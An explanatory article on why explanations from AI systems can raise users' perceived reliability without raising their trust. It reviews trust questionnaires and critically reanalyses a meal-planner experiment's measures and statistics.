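# Why explanations can raise perceived reliability of an AI system without raising trust in it

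## What perceived reliability, perceived accuracy and trust mean, and how studies measure them

Many AI systems show users a reason for their output, such as a sentence of justification, a chart of the factors that counted most, or a photograph with the important region shaded. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) build these explanations and test how they affect people's opinion of the system, often hoping to increase trust in it. In some experiments, including one with an AI meal planner, people who saw explanations rated the system as more reliable, but their trust ratings stayed about the same.

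A person can think an AI system is reliable without trusting it, which sounds odd because "reliable" and "trustworthy" mean nearly the same thing in everyday English. Suppose a woman checks a mole on her arm with a phone app, which outputs "probably benign" and shades the part of the photo that weighed most in that output. In the year she has used it, the app has never crashed or changed its answer about the same mole, and if a friend asks, she says it's reliable. She still books an appointment with a dermatologist because, although she thinks the app performs well, she isn't willing to stake her health on its answer.

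### One app, several judgements

The shading is an *explanation*: information for a user about why an AI system gave a particular output. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the XAI programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, has a similar scope. It covers cases in which an AI reaches a conclusion that someone then has to explain to the user, from the rule-based medical program Mycin to deep neural networks. The shading may not match what went on inside the model, and the woman can't check this from her phone.

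Her *perceived reliability* is her judgement of how dependably the app does its job. *Perceived accuracy* is her judgement of how often its outputs are right, or how close they come. The two judgements can differ even if she thinks carefully about both, since an app that gives the same result for the same mole every time is dependable in one sense but could be wrong every time. *Perceived competence* is her judgement that the app has the ability and the methods for the task, for instance that it responds to the border of the mole and not to the bathroom lighting.

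Perceived accuracy can also change when actual accuracy does not. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), participants gave feedback to a simulated system that detected objects in images. They thought the system became less accurate during the session, although its accuracy stayed constant. When the same team used a text classifier instead, participants thought accuracy was rising, although it was again constant.

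*Trust* is the woman's willingness to depend on the app when something is at stake and the app could fail, for example by letting "probably benign" settle whether she sees a doctor. *Trustworthiness* consists of the properties of the app that would justify her trust, whether or not she knows about them. *Perceived trustworthiness* is what she believes about those properties.

*Reliance* is how far she acts on the app's advice. Researchers measure it by whether people follow a system's advice, change an answer after seeing it, or stay close to a number it suggests. *Appropriate reliance* means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Reliance is weak evidence of trust. The woman might skip the dermatologist only because the next free appointment is four months away, and an observer would then record reliance even though she doesn't trust the app. *Are we measuring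 trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) separates "perceived trust", which people report, from "demonstrated trust", which they show in behaviour, and notes that researchers have focused more on measuring perceived trust.

### Why reliability is only one input to trust

The definition of trust as a willingness comes from management research. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) criticized earlier work for confusing trust with its causes and effects. They defined trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another ...". This willingness rests on an expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person trusting, and it must hold whether or not that person can monitor or control the other party.

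In their model, a person starts with a general propensity to trust, which varies between people but stays fairly stable within one person. She then forms beliefs about the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability means skill in a specific domain, so an excellent analyst may still be the wrong person to send to an important customer. Benevolence means wanting to do her good for reasons other than profit. Integrity means keeping to principles she finds acceptable. These beliefs and her propensity produce trust, which is only a willingness. Whether she acts on it also depends on how much risk she sees in the situation. With the same amount of trust, the woman could accept the app's output about a freckle but refuse it about a mole that has changed shape.

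Mayer and colleagues argued that predictability is not enough for trust. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, and an employee who knows this keeps bad news to herself. They also argued that ability is not enough. A junior colleague may not admit a mistake to a potential mentor who is highly skilled and known for integrity, because the mentor has no particular attachment to her and might use the information for the company's benefit.

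The model fits people better than software. Mayer and colleagues restricted their definition to a party whom the truster sees as acting with volition, and it is unclear what benevolence would mean for an app that checks moles. Reliability also has no settled place in the model. When they sorted another scholar's list of trust factors into their own, they put reliability under integrity, presumably because an unreliable person breaks promises, but an unreliable app would more naturally count as lacking ability.

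John Lee and Katrina See adapted the idea to machines in *Trust in Automation: Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2004). They divided what people base their trust on into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does, including its reliability and past record. Process is how the system does it and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why the system exists and whether its designers meant it for this use. The woman's year of steady answers is evidence about performance, and the shaded photo is evidence about process. The shading has no bearing on purpose, such as whether the company built the app to catch melanoma or to sell skin cream. Lee and See also treated trust as an attitude, which comes before willingness on the path from belief to behaviour, so two researchers can mean slightly different things by "trust".

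In both accounts, a person can raise her estimate of reliability while some other doubt holds her trust down. If nothing else changes, though, a higher estimate of reliability should raise trust at least a little, so neither account implies that trust should stay flat. Mayer and colleagues assigned no weights to their factors and did not say how low any one of them can fall before trust fails. The meal planner result is consistent with their theory, but nobody could have predicted it from the theory alone.

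### Where the questionnaires draw the line

McGrath and colleagues (2025), writing in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*, cite a review that identified 30 separate scales for measuring trust. The scales differ in whether questions about reliability count as questions about trust.

The most influential of these scales is probably the checklist that Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published in 2000. People rate 12 statements about a system from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). One statement is about reliability, alongside others about trust, deception and harm, but the checklist has no separate reliability score. Many later scales borrow from it, although its foundations are not strong. An expert review in *Trust in Automation* (2025), an entry in the HRI Scale Database of questionnaires for human–robot interaction, points out that Jian's team did not report how they turned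 a list of trust words into statements, and that it is unclear whether they ever tested the statements as questionnaire items. In *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues thought the first four statements all measured much the same thing.

Maria Madsen and Shirley Gregor's Human-Computer Trust scale, from the same year, instead treats perceived reliability as one of five parts of trust. The others are perceived technical competence, perceived understandability, faith, and personal attachment. Each part has five of the scale's 25 statements, so if explanations raise perceived reliability and nothing else falls, the trust score also rises. Yet, as Hoffman and colleagues observed, the scale never explicitly refers to trust. The statements closest to a willingness to depend on the system are in the faith part, where people say whether they would believe the system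 over themselves when unsure.

Aalto University's *Human Computer trust*, a short guide to the scale, divides it into cognitive components, which include reliability, and affective components, which it names as the strongest indicators of trust. An explanation that changed only people's answers to the reliability statements would therefore change one of the weaker indicators. The guide also notes that nobody had yet reported a full validation of the scale. Its internal consistency is high, at 0.94 out of a maximum of 1, which means that people who score high on some statements tend to score high on the rest. This is usually desirable in a questionnaire, but less so for a researcher who hopes to see the components change separately.

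The reliability statements in this scale also emphasise consistency. They cover whether the system responds the same way under the same conditions and whether it analyses problems consistently. None of them covers how often the system is right, so a person could agree with all five and have no opinion about accuracy.

Moritz Körber's 2018 Trust in Automation questionnaire follows the theory more closely because it scores trust separately from the beliefs that contribute to it. It has 19 statements, each with five answer options from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and six subscales (groups of statements that researchers score together). The Reliability/Competence subscale has six statements and Trust in Automation has two. The others cover understandability and predictability, familiarity with similar systems, the developers' intentions, and the person's general propensity to trust.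 But the Reliability/Competence subscale combines judgements of reliability and competence, and it also partly measures perceived accuracy because it includes statements about errors and malfunctions.

Many studies ask only one question per concept. Hoffman and colleagues put the minimum at two, one on trust in the machine's outputs and one on whether the person would follow its advice, and they cite a 2003 scale by Adams and colleagues that has just these two. Single questions nominally separate the concepts, but each measurement then depends on one wording, which can be poor. For example, an item in the Cahour-Forzy scale, which researchers developed with cruise control in mind, asks both whether the tool is reliable and whether it is safe, but the answers run from "not at all safe" to "completely safe", so someone who finds the cruise control reliable but not safe can't report both judgments.

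| Statement or question | Instrument | What the answer counts towards |
|---|---|---|
| "The system is reliable" | Jian and colleagues | Trust, with no separate reliability score |
| "The system performs reliably" | Madsen and Gregor | Perceived reliability, as a part of trust |
| "I can rely on the system to function properly" | Madsen and Gregor | Perceived reliability, as a part of trust |
| "The system works reliably" | Körber | Reliability/Competence, apart from trust |
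| "I can rely on the system" | Körber | Trust, apart from reliability |
| "Do you trust it?" | Adams and colleagues | Trust, from one answer |

Madsen and Gregor count "I can rely on the system to function properly" as a measure of reliability, while Körber counts "I can rely on the system" as a measure of trust. The different labels are defensible because "to function properly" is about the machine, and the shorter statement is closer to a readiness to depend on it. But a participant ticking boxes at the end of a half-hour online study could easily miss the difference.

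"Trust in Automation" is the title of Körber's questionnaire and also a common label for Jian's checklist, so "the Trust in Automation scale" in a paper may refer to either. The difference matters because only Körber's questionnaire has a trust score that leaves reliability out.

### What the question is about

A trust question must also specify what is being trusted, which could be AI in general, this system, this one output, or the explanation. Körber's questionnaire covers several objects of trust by design. The propensity statements concern automated systems in general, the developer statements concern people, and most of the rest concern the system in front of the participant.

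For example, the woman with the mole may have little trust in AI, quite a lot in this app, and none in its verdict on a blurry photo. She may also find the shading convincing as information because it shows that the app responded to a hair. Her trust in the explanation then goes up while her trust in the output goes down, and both changes are sensible.

*Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (Newen, Bodemer and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which participants rated first image classifiers and then explanations. The 196 participants imagined that they ran a company and had to choose between classifiers, which were programs that recognised handwritten digits. One group saw accuracy percentages. The other saw the percentages and, in a further task, pictures from a method called Unsupervised DeepView, which maps the images on which a classifier is uncertain. Participants rated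 the classifiers for trustworthiness, reliability, competence, accuracy and understandability. They then filled in a German trust scale of the Jian type, reworded to refer to the explanation instead of the system, with items such as "I can trust this explanation".

The two groups did not differ on the trust items of that scale. One group rated percentages and the other rated a picture, so the result means that people trusted the picture about as much as the percentages. It does not show how much they trusted the classifiers or whether explanations leave that trust unchanged, because the study did not compare the same classifier with and without the picture.

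A questionnaire statement can contain the word "trust" without measuring trust. The Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which Hoffman and colleagues developed for XAI research, includes a statement that the explanation lets the user judge when to trust the system and when not to. Someone who strongly agrees with it may well have just learned from the explanation to trust the system less.

Data also show a gap between how people judge a system and how they judge its individual outputs. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the UK 15 skin-lesion predictions each. Every prediction came with a malignancy score, a reliability score and a map of the pixels that influenced the model. Each person saw one of five sets, which differed in how good the predictions were. The set a person saw explained 6.4% of the variation in trust in the individual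 predictions, but only 0.2% of the variation in scores on a 30-item questionnaire about the system as a whole, completed after the last case.

### Why the scores have to stay apart

A divergence is a case in which explanations change one of these measures and leave another unchanged, or move it the other way. Researchers cannot detect a divergence from a score that adds the measures together. Suppose an explanation raises the score on each of the six reliability statements in Körber's 19-statement questionnaire by half a point and leaves the other answers unchanged, including those to the two trust statements. The total rises by three points. If the researcher reports that total as trust, readers will conclude that explanations raise trust, even though the trust answers did not change.

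Researchers do report such totals. Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; but Explanations Do*, tested explanations for an AI that recommended settings for a simulated egg cooker. They took a higher total on Körber's questionnaire as a sign that people trust systems with explanations more overall. They also printed every subscale, and the two-statement trust score had risen as well, so their conclusion does not depend on the total, which could not have shown this by itself. Newen and colleagues likewise averaged the ratings of trustworthiness, reliability, competence, accuracy and understandability into one score for each classifier, though they showed the single ratings beside it. A total can rise without any change in trust, and it can also hide a fall in trust if reliability rises by a similar amount.

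Studies need to ask about trust and accuracy separately, but separate questions may not be enough to distinguish them. For every lesion, Ventura and colleagues had participants use separate sliders to rate their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its estimated accuracy. Trust and trustworthiness correlated at .93, trustworthiness and accuracy at .91, and trust and accuracy at .87, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The team merged the first two into a single measure and concluded that people may not reliably tell the concepts apart without guidance. Participants may also have given similar answers simply because all three sliders were about the same picture.

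These correlations are a reason for caution about any study that measures each concept with a single question. Group averages could still diverge, because a shift that everyone shares doesn't change a correlation. If an explanation raised each person's accuracy rating by five points and left their trust rating unchanged, the averages would move apart, but the correlation within that group would stay the same. Ventura and colleagues could not have detected such a shift, since all their participants judged the cases with the same explanation panel on the screen.

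## An experiment in which reliability ratings rose and trust ratings did not

The meal planner comes from a study at the University of California, Santa Barbara. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), Chen, Luo and Sra asked people to choose meals for someone with type 2 diabetes, with advice from an AI, and collected separate ratings of reliability, accuracy and trust. In the two groups that saw explanations, the average reliability rating rose by about three quarters of a point on a seven-point scale, while average trust fell slightly.

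The team found this gap in a study that was mainly about how to stop people from accepting AI advice without thinking. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had tackled the same problem in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), using "cognitive forcing functions". The term comes from medicine, where a checklist or a compulsory pause can make a doctor think again before settling on a diagnosis. In the 2021 experiment, 199 participants looked at photos of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation straight away, while others had to click a button to see them, wait 30 seconds, or make their own choice first. These obstacles made people less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, but people rated the designs that helped most the worst, and trusted them less.

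### Twenty pairs of meals

Chen and colleagues recruited 108 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and screened out anyone with medical expertise in diabetes. They randomly assigned 18 people to each of six groups. For each of 20 pairs of meals, participants chose three times which meal would keep blood sugar steadier. The first time, they chose alone. The second time, they saw the AI's choice without an explanation. The third time, they also got their group's form of help and could keep or change their answer.

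Everyone therefore made a choice before seeing any advice, which is one of the forcing designs that Buçinca and colleagues had tested. Choosing first had already pushed even the people who got only an explanation to think for themselves. Their ratings may not apply to an app that shows its advice and reasons together, as most apps would.

The AI was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024 that newer models have since overtaken. Participants earned $10.15 an hour, plus a $1 bonus if they got more than 75% of their choices right. The experiment was a weak test of trust because participants didn't have to eat the meals, so they risked only the bonus by following bad advice.

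The researchers decided which meal was right by calculating the share of each meal's calories that came from protein, fat and carbohydrates. A meal counted as balanced if protein supplied 20–32% of its calories and fat supplied 20–35%. If only one meal was balanced, it was the right answer. If both or neither were balanced, the right answer was the meal with the smaller share of calories from carbohydrates.

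This rule can give surprising answers. Suppose two meals have 500 calories each. The first gets 28% of them from protein, 27% from fat and 45% from carbohydrates, and the second gets 40%, 36% and 24%. Only the first is balanced, so it is the correct choice, even though it has nearly twice as much carbohydrate. An AI that recommended the second meal because it had fewer carbohydrates would be wrong, but many participants would probably find its reason sensible.

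Chen and colleagues based the rule on guidance from the American Diabetes Association. But Kushner (2019), in *Letter to the Editor Re*, pointed out that the association's 2018 standards of care give no single ideal split of calories for people with diabetes and recommend fitting the split to the individual. In the results below, the AI is right or wrong according to the researchers' rule, and a dietitian might disagree with some of those verdicts.

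### Six kinds of help

The groups differed only in what they got the third time they chose:

- Text explanations gave a short reason for the AI's choice, for example that one meal had fewer carbohydrates. The researchers told GPT-4o to write about carbohydrates, protein and fat, and to leave out detailed ingredients.
- Visual explanations marked and labelled the foods in each photo and added brief nutritional information.
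- AI confidence levels were two percentages, one for how sure the AI was and one for how likely the participant was to choose correctly. GPT-4o estimated the second from the participant's earlier choices.
- In the human feedback group, participants entered their own confidence and their guess at the AI's confidence.
- AI-driven questions prompted people to think about how the foods in the two meals would affect blood sugar.
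- The performance visualization was a bar chart of how many past questions the AI and the participant had each got right and wrong.

Only the text and visual versions count as explanations, and the visual version barely does. It showed which foods the AI had recognised, so users could spot a mistake, but it did not explain why those foods favoured one meal. Chen and colleagues classed the other four aids as cognitive forcing functions. That label is questionable for the confidence levels, because Buçinca and colleagues had used a similar display as one of the ordinary designs they compared their forcing functions with.

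### How the ratings changed

Participants filled in a questionnaire before and after the task, but the first asked about AI tools they already used, such as ChatGPT, and the second asked about the meal planner. The table shows each group's average before and after, on scales where 7 is the most favourable answer.

| Aid | Perceived reliability | Perceived accuracy | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text explanations | 4.72 to 5.56 (p = 0.048) | 5.11 to 5.44 (p = 0.272) | 5.17 to 4.89 (p = 0.368) |
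| Visual explanations | 5.28 to 6.00 (p = 0.005) | 5.33 to 5.61 (p = 0.166) | 5.33 to 5.06 (p = 0.420) |
| AI confidence levels | 5.00 to 5.72 (p = 0.114) | 5.00 to 5.67 (p = 0.039) | 5.22 to 5.00 (p = 0.206) |
| Human feedback | 4.50 to 4.78 (p = 0.318) | 4.72 to 4.78 (p = 0.592) | 4.61 to 4.28 (p = 0.417) |
| AI-driven questions | 5.44 to 5.44 (p = 0.857) | 5.61 to 5.61 (p = 0.951) | 5.67 to 5.28 (p = 0.100) |
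| Performance visualization | 4.78 to 4.33 (p = 0.210) | 4.72 to 4.44 (p = 0.543) | 5.06 to 4.28 (p = 0.032) |

The p-values come from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes in people's ratings by size and compares the rises with the falls. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if ratings had no real tendency to rise or fall. The researchers tested each rating separately and called a change significant if its p-value was below 0.05.

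In both explanation groups, perceived reliability rose significantly, but the changes in perceived accuracy and trust were not significant. Perceived accuracy rose a little in both groups, though less than reliability did, and trust fell.

Multiplying these averages by the 18 people in each group gives totals in points on the answer scale. In the text group, reliability ratings rose by 15 points in total, accuracy ratings rose by 6, and trust ratings fell by 5. In the visual group, reliability rose by 13, accuracy rose by 5, and trust fell by 5. The drop in trust would equal five people in each group lowering their answer by one point while everyone else gave the same answer as before. The groups are too small to establish that trust stayed the same, but there is no sign that it rose along with reliability.

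In the group shown confidence levels, perceived accuracy was the only rating that rose significantly, perhaps because a percentage next to each answer makes people think about accuracy. The reliability rating rose by 0.72 points, exactly as much as in the visual group, but missed significance because people's changes were less consistent. The two groups therefore differ less than the p-values alone would lead a reader to think. Trust again fell slightly.

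Average trust fell in all six groups, and one of the falls was significant. It's unclear which aid was responsible. Chen and colleagues' results table lists that fall under the performance chart, but their text attributes it to the AI-driven questions, and the other results for these two groups are swapped as well. Two participants' comments fit the text better, but they aren't enough to settle the question. One person in the question group complained that the AI kept mentioning pizza when there was obviously none on the plate, while someone in the chart group said the bars gave them a visual "faith" in the AI.

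The paper also contains two incompatible statements about trust. Chen and colleagues write in the abstract that some of the aids "improved trust when AI reasoning clues were provided", but when they later discuss how trust changed, they write that they observed no increase in any condition. The averages support the second statement.

The abstract may instead refer to a "trust and comfort" score from the end of the study, which combined three questions: how much people trusted the AI's judgement compared with their own, whether its help had increased their trust, and how comfortable they would be relying on it. People who saw visual or text explanations averaged 5.43 and 5.11, against 4.19 for human feedback and 4.04 for the performance chart. This isn't evidence that explanations raised trust, because every group got an aid and the weaker ones may have lowered it. The question about increased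 trust could have helped, but the researchers reported only the combined score.

### What people did with the advice

The researchers also counted separately how often people changed their answers when the AI was right and when it was wrong. The AI was right in 1,674 (77.5%) of the 2,160 trials (108 people with 20 pairs each).

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, kept | 1,131 | 109 |
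| Right answer, changed to wrong | 62 | 94 |
| Wrong answer, changed to right | 200 | 19 |
| Wrong answer, kept | 281 | 264 |

People started with the right answer in 203 of the cases where the AI was wrong. After getting its advice, they changed 94 of those answers, nearly half, to the wrong one. Chen and colleagues see this as over-reliance, and the number of changed answers does look bad.

But people also ignored a lot of good advice. When they had started with the wrong answer and the AI was right, they switched only 200 times out of 481, or 42% of the time. When they had started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, they switched 46% of the time. There were only two meals to choose from, and in both situations the person and the AI had picked different ones. If people had relied on the AI appropriately, they would have switched much more often when it was right than when it was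 wrong, but they switched slightly less often.

As a result, the advice didn't help much. People were right in 64.6% of trials before the change and 67.5% after it. Someone who copied the AI every time would have averaged 77.5%, enough to earn the bonus.

These numbers don't measure the effect of explanations, because people almost certainly changed their answers before seeing any explanations. The 375 changed answers in the table match the rates of change that the paper gives for the step when people who had first chosen alone saw the AI's choice. They are far too many for the later step, when the explanations and other aids appeared.

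About 164 of the 375 changes also come from the performance-chart group. People in that group changed 46% of their answers when they first saw the AI's choice, compared with 7–18% in the other groups. All six groups had supposedly had the same experience up to that point, and chance is unlikely to produce such a large gap. Whatever went wrong may also explain some of the 81 odd cases in which people abandoned an answer that the AI agreed with.

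To measure the aids' effect, the researchers compared how far people followed the AI when it was right with how far they followed it when it was wrong, before and after the aid appeared. This measure improved slightly but not significantly in the text and visual groups, and it improved significantly with the confidence levels. One passage also reports a significant improvement with the AI-driven questions, but a later passage describes reliance in that group as getting worse. So people who saw explanations rated the AI as more reliable than the tools they had used before, but the explanations did not clearly change how selectively they followed it.

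Explanations may still have helped people choose better meals. Chen and colleagues conclude that text explanations and confidence levels significantly improved the accuracy of people's choices, but visual explanations did not. In one passage, however, they credit the visual explanations with the improvement instead. In the text group, people who called themselves familiar with managing diabetes got 72.5% of their choices right, not significantly more than the 69.4% for everyone else.

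### How the researchers explain the result

Chen and colleagues offer several reasons why trust did not rise with reliability. For text explanations, they suggest that a written reason helps people understand the AI's choice, which makes the AI seem more reliable, but also gives them more to process, which could lower their trust. They cite a significant change in the complexity rating, from 5.11 to 5.78, as a sign that people found the system more complex, although 7 on that scale meant "very simple". They also suggest that some explanations did not fit people's existing ideas of how the AI worked.

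The researchers argue that people shown visual explanations can consider a system reliable because its suggestions seem good, yet still not want it to guide their decisions. They think trust also depends on how transparent the system is and how much agency the user has. A person who sees labelled foods but no reasoning may not know how to check the AI's choice, and so may hesitate to rely on it.

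In both explanation groups, participants who began with high trust tended to report less of it afterwards. In the text group, those who began with medium trust generally reported more. As another explanation, the researchers suggest that the most trusting people expected more from the system than it delivered, while the others adjusted their trust to what they saw.

Finally, they suggest that people used the explanations to learn the task. Someone who repeatedly reads that a meal is better because it has fewer carbohydrates may start checking the carbohydrates herself. She could then make better choices and think well of the AI that taught her, but feel less need to depend on it.

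## What that experiment's questionnaire and statistics can support

All of those accounts assume that participants came to see the AI as more reliable without trusting it more. Chen and colleagues printed their questions and most of the numbers needed to check this. The gap between the two ratings is probably not due to chance, but it is much harder to show that the explanations caused it or that it has much to do with trust.

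### Different questions before and after

Between the two questionnaires, the subject changed from familiar AI tools to the meal planner. The wording changed too, most of all for trust.

| Rating | Before the task | After the task |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | "How reliable have you found the AI's responses to be?" | "How reliable did you find the AI's assistance?" |
| Accuracy | Whether the AI gives accurate and relevant answers to the person's queries | Whether the AI's information is accurate and relevant, going by what the person knows about meals for diabetics |
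| Complexity | "How easy was it to interact with the AI of your choice?" | "How clear and understandable was the AI's assistance in helping you choose a meal?" |
| Trust | No question uses the word | "How much did you trust the AI's judgment compared to your own?" |

It's hard to tell which question the starting trust score came from. Chen and colleagues grouped the "before" questions under the heading "Trust Baseline", and seven of them are about AI. Four match the ratings of satisfaction, complexity, reliability and accuracy. The other three ask how easy the AI's answers are to understand, how well it handles complex queries, and how likely the person is to keep using AI for decisions. The last is the closest to trust, but people often keep using things they don't trust.

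This mismatch alone could make the reliability and trust scores diverge. Suppose a participant uses ChatGPT at work and has no plans to stop, so she answers 6 when asked if she will keep using AI. She rates its reliability at 5 because it once gave her the title of a book that doesn't exist. After the task, she gives the meal planner 6 for reliability, since it only had to choose between two plates. She thinks its judgement is about as good as her own, so she picks 4, the middle of the scale, for trust. Her reliability score has risen by one point and her trust score has fallen by two, although she hasn't changed her mind about anything.

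Comparing the AI with her own judgement causes another problem. If the explanations teach her to look at carbohydrates, she may come to trust both the AI and herself more, and her answer would then stay the same. If only her confidence in herself grew, her answer would go down. Chen and colleagues suggest that people treated the explanations as lessons and became surer of their own choices. That may be right, but their answers to this question would then look like a loss of trust in the AI even if there wasn't one.

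Another problem with the "after" question on accuracy is that it asks people to rely on their experience or knowledge of what diabetics should eat, but the researchers had excluded anyone with medical expertise in diabetes. Participants rated their familiarity with the condition at 4.09 out of 7 on average. Some may have had little relevant knowledge or experience, which could be one reason accuracy ratings changed less than reliability ratings.

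Chen and colleagues asked participants directly how their trust had changed during the task. But the answers ran from 1 ("no change") to 7 ("changed completely"), so a participant could answer 7 whether their trust had risen or fallen sharply. Both explanation groups averaged 4.17, which doesn't show whether their trust went up or down. Some other experiments avoid most of these problems by asking identical questions before and after.

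### No group went without an aid

Even identical questions would not have shown that the explanations caused the rise in reliability. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for when writing or reviewing*, put the lack of a proper control group first on their list. People's answers can change between two measurements because they have got used to the task or because time has passed. *High prevalence of potential biases threatens the interpretation of trials* (2011), a review of medical trials, likewise points out that comparing patients only with their own earlier scores can't separate the effect of a treatment from that of anything else that happened meanwhile.

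In the meal experiment, participants saw the AI's choice for every pair of meals before they got any explanation, and the researchers collected no ratings at that point. They also had no group that saw only the AI's choices. The rise in perceived reliability could therefore come from the AI's choices alone.

The AI may well have seemed reliable because it often agreed with participants. Based on the counts of kept and changed answers, it picked the meal that the participant had first chosen in 1,476 of the 2,160 trials (68%). Most participants had no record of which answers were right, so this agreement was one of the few signs of quality they had. Chen and colleagues come close to this interpretation in their comments on the visual explanations.

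The other four groups partly substitute for a control group. This table shows how much each average changed and the difference between the two changes.

| Aid | Change in reliability | Change in trust | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text explanations | +0.83 | −0.28 | 1.11 |
| Visual explanations | +0.72 | −0.28 | 1.00 |
| AI confidence levels | +0.72 | −0.22 | 0.94 |
| Human feedback | +0.28 | −0.33 | 0.61 |
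| AI-driven questions | 0.00 | −0.39 | 0.39 |
| Performance visualization | −0.44 | −0.78 | 0.33 |

Average trust fell in all six groups, and reliability did better than trust in each of them. If each group had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of reliability doing better in all six would be 1 in 64, so the gap is unlikely to be luck. But the gap also appeared in groups that saw no explanations, and it was almost as large among people who saw two percentages and no reasons as among people who saw labelled photos. Something all the groups shared probably explains part of the gap, and the obvious candidates are the mismatched questions and the AI's advice.

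The gap averaged 1.06 points in the two explanation groups and 0.57 in the other four, so a gap about half as large appeared without explanations. This comparison is only a rough guide, because the other groups got aids of their own, and being quizzed about blood sugar could also change a person's ratings.

Comparing the groups with each other also changes the result for trust. The researchers assigned people to groups at random and gave them all the same questions, so the mismatch affects every group alike. On average, perceived reliability rose by 0.64 points more in the explanation groups than in the other four, and trust fell by 0.15 points less. Compared with the other aids, explanations were therefore associated with slightly higher trust and clearly higher perceived reliability, although the before-and-after figures alone make them appear to have lowered trust a little. The two ratings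 still diverge in this comparison, but by less, and they no longer move in opposite directions.

The mix-up between the last two groups' results does not affect these averages, because neither group saw explanations. The end-of-study scores don't help resolve it, because the text and table also disagree about those two groups' scores.

### The complexity scale runs the other way

Chen and colleagues cite the rise in the complexity rating as evidence that the effort of reading text explanations held trust back. But high numbers mean "simple" on the printed questionnaire, so people who saw text explanations rated the meal planner as simpler than the AI tools they already used.

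The researchers might have flipped the scores before analysing them, so that a high number did mean complex, but their comments make this unlikely. They seem to have read the same scale in both directions. In the visual group the averages were 5.94 and 6.22, and the researchers write that complexity stayed low and that people found the system easy to use. In the confidence-level group the averages were almost the same, 5.83 and 6.11, but the researchers describe the starting score as relatively high complexity.

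Another of their results makes more sense on the printed scale, where low numbers mean complex. The complexity rating fell from 5.33 to 4.06 in one group, identified in the text as the people who had to answer the AI's questions. On that scale, the drop means that people who had to answer extra questions found the system harder to deal with, which is unsurprising. Chen and colleagues instead take the drop to mean that the system seemed less complex, which they call counterintuitive, and suggest that the questions focused people's thinking.

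That was also the group in which trust fell most, so effort may have lowered trust there, as the researchers propose. But effort can't explain why average trust also fell in both explanation groups, where the system seemed simpler.

The complexity ratings have the same weakness as the trust ratings, since the "before" question was about how easy it was to interact with a chatbot and the "after" question was about how clear the planner's help was. A one-sentence reason about carbohydrates could easily score higher on clarity than a chatbot scores on ease of use. So the rise in ratings is weak evidence that explanations made anything simpler, and no evidence that they made anything more complex.

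### Thirty tests

The researchers tested five ratings in six groups, for a total of 30 tests. With a threshold of 0.05, each test has a 5% chance of giving a significant result when nothing has changed, so 30 such tests would give one or two false positives on average. Makin and Orban de Xivry give the example of a team that scanned a dead salmon's brain during a task about other people's thoughts. The scan showed significant brain activity until the team corrected for the number of tests.

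The simplest correction is Bonferroni, one of those that *How to Use and Report on p-values* (2024) recommends. It divides the threshold by the number of tests, so for 30 tests the threshold drops from 0.05 to about 0.0017. None of the 30 results passes, because the smallest p-value, for reliability in the visual group, is 0.005.

Someone who cared only about reliability before seeing any results could fairly correct for just the six reliability tests, which gives a significance threshold of 0.05 / 6, or about 0.0083. The result for visual explanations passes, but the result for text explanations, with a p-value of 0.048, is well above the threshold. The evidence that text explanations raise perceived reliability is therefore much weaker than the evidence for visual ones, even though the rise with text is slightly larger.

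The Bonferroni correction is probably too strict here because the 30 tests are not independent. Each participant gave all five ratings, and someone who liked the planner probably rated it higher on several of them. Chen and colleagues also marked at least seven of the 30 changes as significant, far more than the one or two expected by chance. Something did change between the two questionnaires, which is unsurprising because the second asked different questions about a different system.

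### Comparing the two changes

The central finding is that perceived reliability rose significantly and trust did not. These two separate p-values can't show that perceived reliability changed more than trust did.

Andrew Gelman (2005), in *The difference between "statistically significant" and "not statistically significant"*, gives an example in which two experiments produce estimated effects of 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10 (the typical size of the error that chance produces in an estimate). The first effect is significant, with a p-value of about 0.01, and the second is not. The difference between them is 15, with a standard error of about 14 because it combines the uncertainty in both estimates. Chance could easily produce a difference that large.

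This problem extends beyond results that land just on either side of 0.05. In *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), Gelman shows that the same experiment, run twice, could easily give p-values of 0.2 and 0.005. Researchers often miss this. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* (2021) found that, among studies that could have tested whether males and females respond differently to a treatment, only 29% ran the necessary test.

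Researchers can make the same mistake when comparing groups. *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups are often used* (Bland and Altman, 2011) describes a trial of an "anti-ageing" cream. Wrinkles improved significantly in people who used the cream (p = 0.013) but not in people who used the same cream without the active ingredient (p = 0.11). The trial's researchers took this as proof that the product worked, although the difference between the two groups was not significant.

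Bland and Altman then simulated 10,000 trials in which two treatments had the same effect. In 37% of the trials, one group improved significantly and the other did not. They also worked out that if each group has a probability *P* of showing a significant change, the probability that just one of two groups does so is 2*P*(1 − *P*), which reaches 50% when *P* is one half. With three groups, the probability of a mixed result can reach 75%.

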